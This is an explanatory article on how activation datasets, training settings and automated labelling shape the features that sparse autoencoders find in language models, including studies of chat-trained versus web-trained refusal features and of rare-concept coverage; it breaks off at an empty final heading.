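# Hidden supervision in unsupervised interpretability: how data, training choices and labels shape the features of sparse autoencoders

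## What counts as supervision in an unsupervised method

Each layer of a neural network that processes text produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers want to know what activations encode, but reading the numbers one at a time works badly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, chosen from thousands or millions. Each unit of the SAE, together with its direction, is a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that such features are easier to describe in words than single neurons, though the advantage shrank towards the last layer. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la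 Tour and colleagues (2024) reported an SAE with 16 million features, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The method counts as unsupervised because nobody gives it a list of things to find. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as a search for directions "without a predefined property list", which is accurate for the training objective. But people choose the text that produces the activations, the number of features, and how many can be active at once, and people or language models name the features afterwards. A researcher who already has certain concepts in mind can influence the results at any of these points without labeling any training data.

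### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The supervised way to find a concept in a network is to train a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer represents whether a text is in French. She collects a thousand sentences, labels each one as French or not, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the layer's activations. If the classifier also does well on new sentences, the activations carry the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, places the heyday of this work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to test whether a layer's activations encoded syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. In each case the researchers had to choose the concept first, because a probe can only test for the concept it was trained to predict.

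A sparse autoencoder receives only activations, so Barez and colleagues recommend it for exploring what features exist. They recommend probes and other supervised methods once researchers have chosen a concept to study.

### The equations, and one activation worked through

In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, a sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and computes

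c = ReLU(Mx + b)

M is a table of learned numbers with one row per feature. Each row, written f₁, f₂ and so on, is that feature's direction, scaled to length one. Multiplying M by x measures how far the activation points along each direction. The offsets in b, one per feature, work as thresholds when they are negative, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. What remains is c, which holds one number per feature, most of them zero. The number of rows in M is the dictionary size, which Cunningham and colleagues set as a multiple of d. The decoder then adds the active directions back together:

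x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. (Later designs usually learn separate directions for the encoder and the decoder.) Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The term ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the numbers in c, and the researcher sets its weight, α. The penalty uses this sum instead of the number of active features because a count stays flat under small changes, leaving no slope for training to follow.

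For example, take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three features, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let α be 0.1. The activation x = (3, 4) extends 3 units along f₁, 4 along f₂ and 5 along f₃. With offsets b = (−3, −4, 0), only the third feature is active, so c = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact copy, and the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. With offsets b = (0, 0, −5), the encoder gives c = (3, 4, 0) instead. This also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, but with two features active the penalty is larger, and the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7.

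The data may also contain a second activation, (2, 0). The first set of offsets again leaves only f₃ active, at 1.2, which gives a poor reconstruction of (0.72, 0.96) and a loss of 2.68. The second set gives c = (2, 0, 0), an exact copy, for a loss of 0.2. The better set on average therefore depends on how often each activation occurs. If (2, 0) makes up more than about 7.5 per cent of the data, the second set has the lower average loss and f₃ stops activating. Real training can adjust far more than a choice between two sets of offsets, so the example exaggerates the effect, but there too the mix of texts determines which features lower the loss enough to be kept.

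Many sparse autoencoders now drop the penalty and fix the number of active features. In a top-k design, the encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and no offsets, the toy dictionary reproduces both activations exactly, using f₃ for one and f₁ for the other. Gao and colleagues adopted this design because it controls sparsity without a coefficient to tune. It also removes a side effect of the penalty, which reduces a feature's value even when the feature belongs in the sum. The average number of features active on one input is the sparsity level, or L0. Under the penalty, L0 depends on α and is known only after training, whereas in a top-k design the researcher sets it in advance, commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues.

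No concept appears in these formulas, which also leave much undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features of the network always occur together in the activation dataset (the texts or images that researchers run through the network to train the sparse autoencoder), reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. For example, if every French sentence in the dataset is a recipe, a single direction for French recipes can replace separate directions for French and for recipes, but it is no longer enough if the dataset also includes French court rulings.

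### From activations to a published feature

Training is a middle step in a longer process. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline for the later stages, and its settings show roughly what each step involves.

1. Choose a network and a layer. They worked on Gemma 2 9b and Llama 3.1 8b, two openly available language models.
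2. Choose the activation dataset. For Llama this was RedPajama-v2, a large text collection that resembles the data behind the first Llama models.
3. Set the dictionary size and the sparsity level. The Gemma dictionaries had about 16,000 or 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time.
4. Train the sparse autoencoder.
5. Collect activating examples, which are texts on which a given feature is active.
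6. Label the feature. A language model, the explainer, reads the activating examples and writes a short description.
7. Score the label. Another language model, the scorer, tests whether the description predicts where the feature is active.
8. Select the features to report.

Step 5 involves a second choice of text, separate from the activation dataset. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2 through Gemma and found that 15 per cent of the features in the larger dictionary never became active. When they switched to the Pile, which is closer to the sparse autoencoder's training data, the figure fell to 1 per cent. A feature that never becomes active gets no examples and no label, so it is missing from the results even though the sparse autoencoder learned it.

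At step 6 the explainer received 40 examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and the choice of examples affected the label. When the examples came only from one feature's strongest activations, the label described buffers as things that separate or protect. When they came from the feature's whole range, the label also covered the colloquial "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the feature better (0.93 against 0.74 on the detection test described below). For another feature, using the whole range made the label worse. The strongest examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the mixed examples gave a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely above chance.

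### Scoring a label

In simulation, the oldest scoring method, a language model uses a feature's label to predict how strongly the feature will respond at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Simulation takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues introduced two tests that take less and use only yes-or-no judgments.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and a few whole texts, then picks the texts on which the feature should be active. If the label is about positions in American football, the scorer should pick a sentence about a tight end for the Patriots but not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. It should reject a sentence about offensive line coaches if the marked tokens are "about" and "men", even though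 the sentence is about football.

A common way to total the answers is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of activating texts answered yes + share of other texts answered no)

A scorer that accepts 90 of 100 activating texts and rejects 60 of 100 others gets 0.75. A scorer that accepts every text gets 0.5, which is chance level. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored roughly 0.75 on both methods, and labels assigned to features at random scored 0.51.

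Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. The label for one Gemma feature described verbs that link a subject to further information. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the marked words were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any text contains them. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their texts, their ratings correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69) than with detection scores (0.59).

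Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The site had trimmed most of the activating texts so that the token with the strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the label. The site had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from its code, but a rule that only counts marks, and so does not depend on their rebuilt positions, did nearly as well. The language models showed little sign of using the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The problem therefore lies more with the test items than with the scorers, and a high fuzzing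 score on such items is weak evidence for the label.

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) held the features fixed and varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together these choices changed the scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, on both models they tested. Detection scores were the most stable, but only by comparison with the other methods. Fuzzing scores changed even when the label was only reworded. This needn't contradict the human ratings, which measured agreement with people under one set of conditions, not stability across several. It is a problem for step 8, because the ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw of examples had no reliable overlap with the top ten on another draw from the same corpus. Chance therefore largely determines which features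 a researcher publishes as the ten best.

Even a perfectly stable score would measure only whether a label predicts a feature's activity. It would not show whether the researchers had hoped to find the concept from the start or were surprised by it. It also would not show that the label is the only reasonable one, since the narrow and broad labels for the buffer feature both scored well above chance.

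### Hidden supervision

Only some of the choices in the pipeline carry knowledge of particular concepts. Hidden supervision is human knowledge of the concepts sought that enters through something other than labels in the training loss. Two other influences are easy to mistake for hidden supervision.

Some of the variation in a sparse autoencoder's features is arbitrary. Training starts from random numbers set by a value called the seed. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half the features stay the same when only the seed changes. This is a serious problem for the claim that the features are the network's own, but it isn't supervision, because nobody chooses a seed based on what they know about a subject such as French.

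Sparsity is a general assumption about form, namely that a few features are enough to represent any one input. It is not neutral, since a concept present in nearly every text fits it badly. But researchers make the same assumption whether they study legal language or chess.

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether someone looking for a different concept would have chosen differently. The choice of seed and the decision to use sparsity would stay the same. But a researcher who hopes to find a refusal feature, active when a chatbot declines a request, may train on chat logs because they contain refusals, while a colleague interested in French verbs would have no reason to. That choice of data depends on the concept, even though the loss uses no labels.

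The test applies to the reason for a choice, so the same setting can count as supervision in one case and not in another. Fixing k at 64 because other groups do so counts as convention. Trying k = 32, 64 and 128 and keeping whichever produces the expected feature makes the result depend on the researcher's expectations, and so does training with ten seeds and reporting the best-looking one. Quality measures can have the same effect. Gao and colleagues proposed several, one of which is how well a sparse autoencoder recovers features that researchers had hypothesised beforehand. This is reasonable for evaluation, but using it to choose the dictionary size would let a list of expected concepts shape the dictionary.

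The test is hard to apply in practice because papers report settings far more often than motives. Sometimes the motive is plain from the design, as with the chat logs. Otherwise, the best available evidence is an experiment that changes one choice and shows which concepts appear or disappear, which measures how much the choice matters but doesn't show why anyone made it.

### Unlabelled images and human priors

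The choice may also come earlier, from whoever assembled the data. Lao (2026) argues in *Position*, a computer vision paper, that an unlabelled dataset can carry a great deal of human supervision. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, takes its categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A model trained on the photographs without the category names still learns from a collection that people built category by category. Photographers also shape the data by putting the object in the middle of the frame. An image search for "cup" returns cups whose handles mostly point to the right, even though no curator selected them.

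Training objectives also build in such assumptions. A common technique trains a vision model to treat two altered copies of a picture as showing the same thing, which assumes that the picture has one main subject. Lao shows that for DINO, a widely used family of models trained without labels, performance on ImageNet rises with more object-centred pictures and drops when the extra pictures are more generic. Mirroring, one way of altering a picture, is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

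Lao supports this with a survey of the field's three main conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, from 2013 to 2025. The share of CVPR papers with "unsupervised" in the title peaked at nearly 4 per cent in 2021 and had fallen close to 1 per cent by 2025. Lao also had a language model read all 17,435 CVPR papers from 2015 onwards, and the results showed a similar rise and fall. A check by hand of the 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with the word in their titles found that a growing share relied on a network somebody else had already trained, often one of a few families such as DINO or CLIP. Lao presents the counts as descriptive; they describe how authors name and build their methods but don't measure how much human knowledge any method absorbed. The examples of cups and centred objects support the argument better than the statistics do.

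One objection is that every learning system involves human choices, so calling them supervision makes the word meaningless. Lao agrees that some assumptions are unavoidable but argues that this makes stating them more important, and proposes a short checklist on which authors would disclose their data sources, filtering rules and use of pre-trained networks. Lao cares little whether an assumption comes from human taste or from geometry, as long as authors declare it. Hidden supervision is a narrower notion, and neither the term nor the test for it comes from Lao's paper. A rule that keeps only sharp photographs would belong on the checklist but would not be hidden supervision, because someone looking for cups and someone looking for tigers would both adopt it. The WordNet categories do count as hidden supervision, because a person with other concepts in mind would have collected other pictures.

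Lao does not study sparse autoencoders, and the argument needs adjusting before it applies to them, because a sparse autoencoder always describes a network that has already been trained. If the network learned from centred objects, features that reflect this are a correct finding about the network. If the centred objects are only in the activation dataset, the same features may reflect the researcher's choice of pictures more than the network. Distinguishing these cases takes at least two sparse autoencoders, trained on activations from the same network but on different pictures.

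## Web text or chat logs: the search for refusal features

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chatbot from Alibaba with half a billion parameters. They hoped to find features for refusal. One SAE was trained on web pages and the other on chat logs, with everything else kept the same. The model is tiny by today's standards and newer SAE designs have replaced the one they used, so the numbers are dated, but the experiment isolates the effect of the text well.

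Refusal made a good target because a separate measurement of it already existed. Arditi and colleagues (2024) had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. If an SAE splits a layer into meaningful parts, one or a few of its features should be enough to express that direction. Attempts to express it this way with SAEs trained on web text had failed.

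### Two dictionaries for one layer

Kissane and colleagues trained both SAEs with identical settings, giving each 32,768 features and using activations from the middle of the network on 400 million tokens. The web text came from the Pile and the chats from LmSys-Chat-1M, a large collection of conversations between people and various chatbots. They wrapped every Pile document in Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that the training data for both SAEs included the formatting tokens. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text.

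| Training text | Explained variance on chats | Active features on chats | Explained variance on web text | Active features on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys-Chat-1M | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it had trained on, by roughly six points of explained variance, and used fewer features there.

To compute the refusal direction, they ran 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests through the chat model. For each request they kept the activation at the last position, just before the reply begins. They averaged each group and subtracted:

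r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Whatever the two groups share, such as formatting, cancels out, but any systematic difference between them stays in r, even if it is unrelated to refusal.

Doing the same subtraction on an SAE's reconstructions gives that SAE's version of the direction. Because a reconstruction is a sum of features, this version is also a sum:

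r̂ = d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + d₃f₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the average value of feature i on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A feature that averages 1.7 on harmful requests and 0.2 on harmless ones contributes 1.5 units of its direction. Kissane and colleagues ranked the features by the size of dᵢ, kept the top few, refitted their weights and measured how closely the result matched r. It took more than 32 features from the web-trained SAE to match r more closely than a single feature from the chat-trained one. A difference that large would be hard to predict from the six-point gap in explained variance, because explained variance averages over everything in the text.

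They also looked at the three features with the largest dᵢ in each SAE. In the chat-trained SAE, two were active at the end of harmful requests (one often for sexual content) and the third at the end of harmless ones. The web-trained SAE also had a feature for the end of harmless requests, but its other two were hard to interpret. One was active on formatting tokens, often after the assistant's answer, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Another feature in the web-trained SAE responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", which suggests that it represents harm in general, with no particular link to refusing.

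All of these descriptions, including those for the web-trained SAE, are based on activating examples from chat logs. This may put the web-trained SAE at a disadvantage, since a feature that looks muddled in chats might have a clear meaning on web pages. Chats are still the right place to check what a feature does when a chatbot refuses, and the other measurements don't depend on anyone's interpretation of the examples. A causal test also favored the chat-trained SAE, since intervening on its best feature affected refusals more than intervening on the best web-trained one.

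Kissane and colleagues then trained two more SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before it was trained to be a chatbot. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text rebuilt the chatbot's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chatbot's own activations for web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. Even an SAE trained only on users' messages, with a quarter as many tokens, beat the web-trained one.

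### Rare features and inseparable ones

An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training text. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give a simple formula for that risk. If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and the dataset holds U independent tokens, the chance that the feature is completely absent is

(1 − p)^U

A feature active once in 100 million tokens has about a 67 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 40 million tokens, and a 2 per cent chance with 400 million. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, so Koriagin and colleagues use the formula as motivation, not as a guarantee. In their experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with about 32,000 features needed only 40 million different activations, each repeated 16 times, to come within 0.005 of its best explained variance. An SAE can therefore be close to its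 best average reconstruction even when a rare feature is more likely to be missing from its data than present.

Being present isn't enough either. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful requests are much rarer in the Pile than harmful subject matter in general, so spending one of 32,768 features on them would lower the loss very little. (A larger dictionary has more room for rare concepts.)

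Common features can also merge, like French and recipes in the earlier example. Suppose the activations come from two generating features, H = (1, 0) for harmful subject matter and R = (0, 1) for declining a request. If the assistant declines every harmful request and nothing else, the two always occur together in the chats, which gives the activation (1, 1). An SAE with separate features for H and R reconstructs it with the values 1 and 1. An SAE with a single diagonal feature, (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs it just as well with the value 1.41. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the separate features and 0.14 for the combined one, so training favours the combined feature. A top-k design doesn't favour separate features either, because with k = 2 the loss is zero both ways, and with k = 1 only the combined feature reconstructs the activation exactly.

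Under the penalty, adding news reports about bombings, with the activation (1, 0), doesn't give R a feature of its own. If the dictionary has room for two features, the pair with the lowest loss is now H and the diagonal feature, because each text needs only one of them. The dataset still lacks refusals without harmful content, such as a chatbot declining to predict next week's lottery numbers, with the activation (0, 1). The diagonal feature reconstructs these poorly, with a loss of about 0.57, compared with 0.1 for a dictionary that contains R. If there are plenty of news reports, separate features for H and R have the lower average loss once such refusals are more than about an eighth as common as harmful requests. This compares only two dictionaries, and real training could also arrive at directions in between.

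The main theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), about which features an SAE recovers, excludes such cases by assuming that, in any pair of features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Weaker correlations can also cause problems. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a paper mainly about badly chosen sparsity levels, finds that in toy models, when two generating features are positively correlated, the SAE feature for each also includes some of the other. Negatively correlated features mix with the opposite sign, and uncorrelated features don't mix.

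The refusal direction has the same weakness as the SAE. In the toy example, harmful requests average (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0), so r is (1, 1), halfway between H and R. The combined feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with r, while H and R each reach only 0.71 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). An SAE that correctly separated harm from refusal would therefore do worse on a one-feature test than an SAE that merged them. The success of the single chat-trained feature may reflect a real unit of the network or chats in which harm and refusal go together, and we can't tell which from its match with r. Separating harm from refusal wouldn't explain the web-trained SAE's poor result, though, because two separate features would be enough to rebuild r and that SAE needed more than 32.

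### Choosing data with refusal in mind

Kissane and colleagues chose LmSys-Chat-1M because they wanted refusals in the training data, and they openly recommend choosing text this way to make the concepts of interest more frequent in training. Their choice of text, though disclosed, is therefore hidden supervision.

Labels did play a part after training. The 64 pairs defined the reference direction, and the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests determined which of the 32,768 features to examine. A researcher would also collect labelled examples of this kind to train a probe.

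Choosing relevant data is ordinary good practice. A study of refusal needs texts that contain refusals, and since people use a chatbot for chatting, chat logs are arguably a fairer sample of its work than web pages formatted as user messages. But the choice limits what the result can show. The chat-trained SAE is evidence that a refusal feature can be found with suitable text, but not that someone who had never thought of refusal would have found it, since they might well have used general web text. The absence of a clear refusal feature from the web-trained SAE is equally weak evidence about the network, whose activations contained the refusal direction regardless of the text used to train the SAE.

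The study covers one small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and network. Kissane and colleagues list both as limitations. They didn't vary the random seed, so part of the gap between the SAEs' best features could be luck. The base-model experiment is some evidence that the gap isn't all luck, because a second SAE trained on chats also beat the SAE trained on the chatbot's activations for web text.

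Later work compared whole dictionaries. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes 73 SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, a much older language model, and counts how many features in one SAE have a close match in another. The share ranged from 6 per cent (synthetic children's stories against RedPajama) to 29 per cent (the Pile against RedPajama) when only the dataset changed, and was at least 55 per cent when only the seed changed. Several features could match the same partner, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

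Peng and colleagues found more overlap. They trained SAEs on five kinds of text, using two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Between 26 and 59 per cent of features had a match across a pair of datasets. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, there were usually no matches and never more than 15 per cent. They take this as evidence for their theory that the network has a fixed set of basic features and that an SAE recovers the most common ones in its training text. The networks and methods differ too much to compare these percentages with those for GPT-2. But even under this theory, the most favourable to SAEs, the features an SAE recovers first depend on its training text, so one trained on web text could easily miss refusal.

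### Features that carry over to chat models

If SAEs depend so heavily on their training text, one trained on a base model's activations for web text might be useless for a chat model. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained their SAEs on two billion tokens of web-style text, with 65,536 features, of which 100 were active at a time.

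Switching from that text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so the text again mattered more than the model. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better, with only a quarter as many training tokens.

The Qwen2.5 models showed little loss from either switch. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training. If the same was true of Qwen 1.5, the base model Kissane and colleagues used was already fairly close to a chatbot, which would help explain why the choice of model made so little difference in their results.

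Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, and creates few new ones. They gave the base and chat models identical text and examined the roughly 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On those tokens, the number of active features the models shared, divided by the number active in either, was only 0.1 to 0.5. The SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations more accurately than reusing the base model's activations would.

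Their case study was refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones and used these features to rebuild the refusal direction.

| Number of features | Cosine similarity, features chosen in the chat model | Cosine similarity, features chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

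Only five features appeared in both lists of 64, so harmful requests activate largely different features in the chat model. Interventions showed that the features chosen in the chat model influence refusals.

However, even 64 features leave about 74 per cent of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. This fits the earlier result that SAEs trained on web text lack a compact refusal feature. The unexplained part also limits the case for drift, because an SAE trained on the base model can represent a chatbot only with features it already has, so any new concept would be in the part it fails to reconstruct. The experiments show that most of the dictionary carries over and that old features play a part in refusal, but they do not rule out new ones.

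### Text chosen for a purpose

Researchers who want an SAE to learn features for particular concepts can add more text about them to its training data. Kissane and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues (2024), who mixed in synthetic text related to biological weapons. The SAE learned more features on the subject, and in follow-up work such SAEs gave better classifiers for it. This is an especially direct form of hidden supervision, because the researchers chose a topic and deliberately raised its frequency.

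Others restrict the whole dataset to one field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for domain-specific SAEs and compares SAEs trained on medical text with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose collection for Gemma 2. The medical SAEs learned features that were more specific and easier to interpret than Gemma Scope's medical features. The paper also concludes that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires, because little variance remains unexplained. This is weak support, since missing a concept that occurs in very few medical texts would add almost nothing to the unexplained variance.

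Medical text also reveals less about the target than extra text on biological weapons does. Researchers studying drug doses or rare tumours would both choose it, though someone studying legal concepts would not. Hidden supervision is therefore a matter of degree, and a dataset reflects more of the researcher's knowledge when a narrower range of concepts would justify choosing it. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, a public collection trained on 110 million coding tokens per layer, is similarly broad within its field, but its makers also scored every feature for how specific it is to code.

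Another option is to adapt a general SAE, as *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes. Google DeepMind took this approach with Gemma Scope 2, its December 2025 collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The team first trained the SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). For the chat models, the team then continued the training on conversations. The user prompts came from two open collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, and the chat models wrote the replies. Kissane and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Gemma Scope 2, had suggested both continued training and using the model's own replies.

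Conversations are suitable data for studying a chatbot whatever concept a researcher has in mind, so choosing them reveals far less about the target concept than searching for refusals does. The users' prompts still determine which situations come up. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid that dependence by training SAEs without any external dataset.

The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, made a simpler choice for its collection, which covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It trained every SAE on text from the company's pretraining data, including those for Qwen3.5-27B, the only chat-tuned model in the set. Alibaba Cloud gives the amount as half a billion tokens. Using a network's own training data is a natural default, though it still favours common concepts. To find features for a behaviour, the Qwen Team describes comparing examples that show it with examples that don't, the same kind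 of labelled contrast that defined the refusal direction. Because the pretraining data is in-house, outside users who fail to find a feature can't check how often the concept appeared in the text.

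## Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts, but counting the ones an SAE has missed requires a full list of the network's features. Researchers have such a list when they generate the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 generating features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of about 20 active features, with strengths close to 1. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a sparsity level of 20, matching the true values, which no one knows for a real network.

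Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs. In the more realistic of two conditions, the generating features ranged in frequency from about one activation in 16 to about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but the top-k design recovered 43 per cent of the generating features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. The others were BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs; JumpReLU, which learns a cut-off for each feature; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, although Matryoshka found a few more from the middle of the range and missed some of the most common.

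### Why common features come first

The logarithms of the frequencies lie evenly between −1.2 and −5.5, a range of 4.3. If we rank the generating features from common to rare, the one a fraction q of the way down the list has the frequency

p(q) = 10^(−1.2 − 4.3q)

Adding up the frequencies of the top fraction q and dividing by the total gives that group's share of all activity:

share = (1 − 10^(−4.3q)) / (1 − 10^(−4.3)) ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

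For the most common 9 per cent, this is 1 − 10^(−0.387) = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59.

| Most common features | Share of all activity | Frequency of the rarest in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 50% | 1 in 32 |
| 9% | 59% | 1 in 39 |
| 43% | 98.6% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 in 316,000 |

Leaving out a generating feature adds an error of roughly its squared strength whenever it is active. The strengths here are all similar, so the average cost of an omission is nearly proportional to frequency, and omitting the most common feature costs about 20,000 times as much as omitting the rarest. (In a real network strengths vary too, and a rare feature with twice the strength costs four times as much to leave out.)

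An SAE that perfectly reproduced only the top 9 per cent of the generating features would explain roughly 59 per cent of the variance. The measured figure, 71 per cent, is higher because an SAE can approximate the other generating features with directions that match none of them. A researcher who saw only this figure could not tell that more than nine-tenths of the generating features were missing.

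The reason may be slow learning. It can't be lack of room, since the dictionary had a place for every generating feature. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), when frequencies fall as a power of rank, ordinary gradient training takes longer to learn the rarest feature than the most common one, by a factor at least as large as the ratio of their frequencies. By that rule, the rarest feature in the synthetic data would need some 20,000 times as much training as the most common one to be learned equally well. The paper proposes a training method that removes this effect of frequency, and reports better learning of rare features on a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 generating features and an SAE of the same size.

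In the other condition, every generating feature had the same frequency, one activation in 160. The top-k design then recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, and for BatchTopK only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Unequal frequencies therefore don't fully explain their failure. Both results would be consistent with each design failing below a certain frequency. Judging by the unequal condition, that threshold would be near one in 39 for the three weaker designs and near one in 1,100 for top-k, so a frequency of one in 160 would be too low for the three but well above the threshold for top-k. Two conditions are too few to establish this, and Korznikov and colleagues instead attribute top-k's success to its strict limit on active features.

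It is also doubtful that top-k would do as well on a real network. It came first again on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, but on Gemma 2 2B it did little better than versions of itself with partly random, frozen components. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its advantage is an artefact of the simple set-up.

### Chemical elements and London boroughs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2024) related concept frequency to dictionary size in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. To test coverage, they took families of concepts and gave the model a short prompt naming each member, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They collected the five most active features on the last token and had Claude write an explanation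 of each. A person then judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in the largest SAE. Chemical elements that the training text mentioned often almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

They then compared 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each SAE, they found the frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature. This frequency was similar across categories and always slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

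| Dictionary size | Features never active in the sample | Live features | Frequency for an even chance, by this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large therefore lowered the threshold only by a factor of about 11. Some of the apparently dead features may have been very rare, since a feature active once in 12 million tokens has about a 43 per cent chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million.

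Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If an SAE learned one feature for each of the N most common concepts, the rarest concept it learned would have a frequency roughly proportional to 1/N.

The frequencies are approximate, because they come from searching for each name as a separate word, and "lead" usually doesn't mean the metal. A larger uncertainty is whether a concept's frequency matters in the SAEs' training data or in Claude's. The two closely resembled each other, so an element that was rare in one was rare in the other. The refusal experiments are evidence that a researcher's choice of SAE training text affects which concepts get features, because changing the text while keeping the network the same was enough to produce a compact refusal feature.

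The reconstruction may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That is enough to reconstruct the activations, but a person reading the labels would have to think of combining the two features to find the concept.

The coverage test also started from lists that people had written. The table of the elements is complete, so gaps in the SAEs' coverage of it are easy to count. There is no list of the concepts that would surprise us, so we don't know what share of them the SAEs missed.

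### Splitting old features and adding new ones

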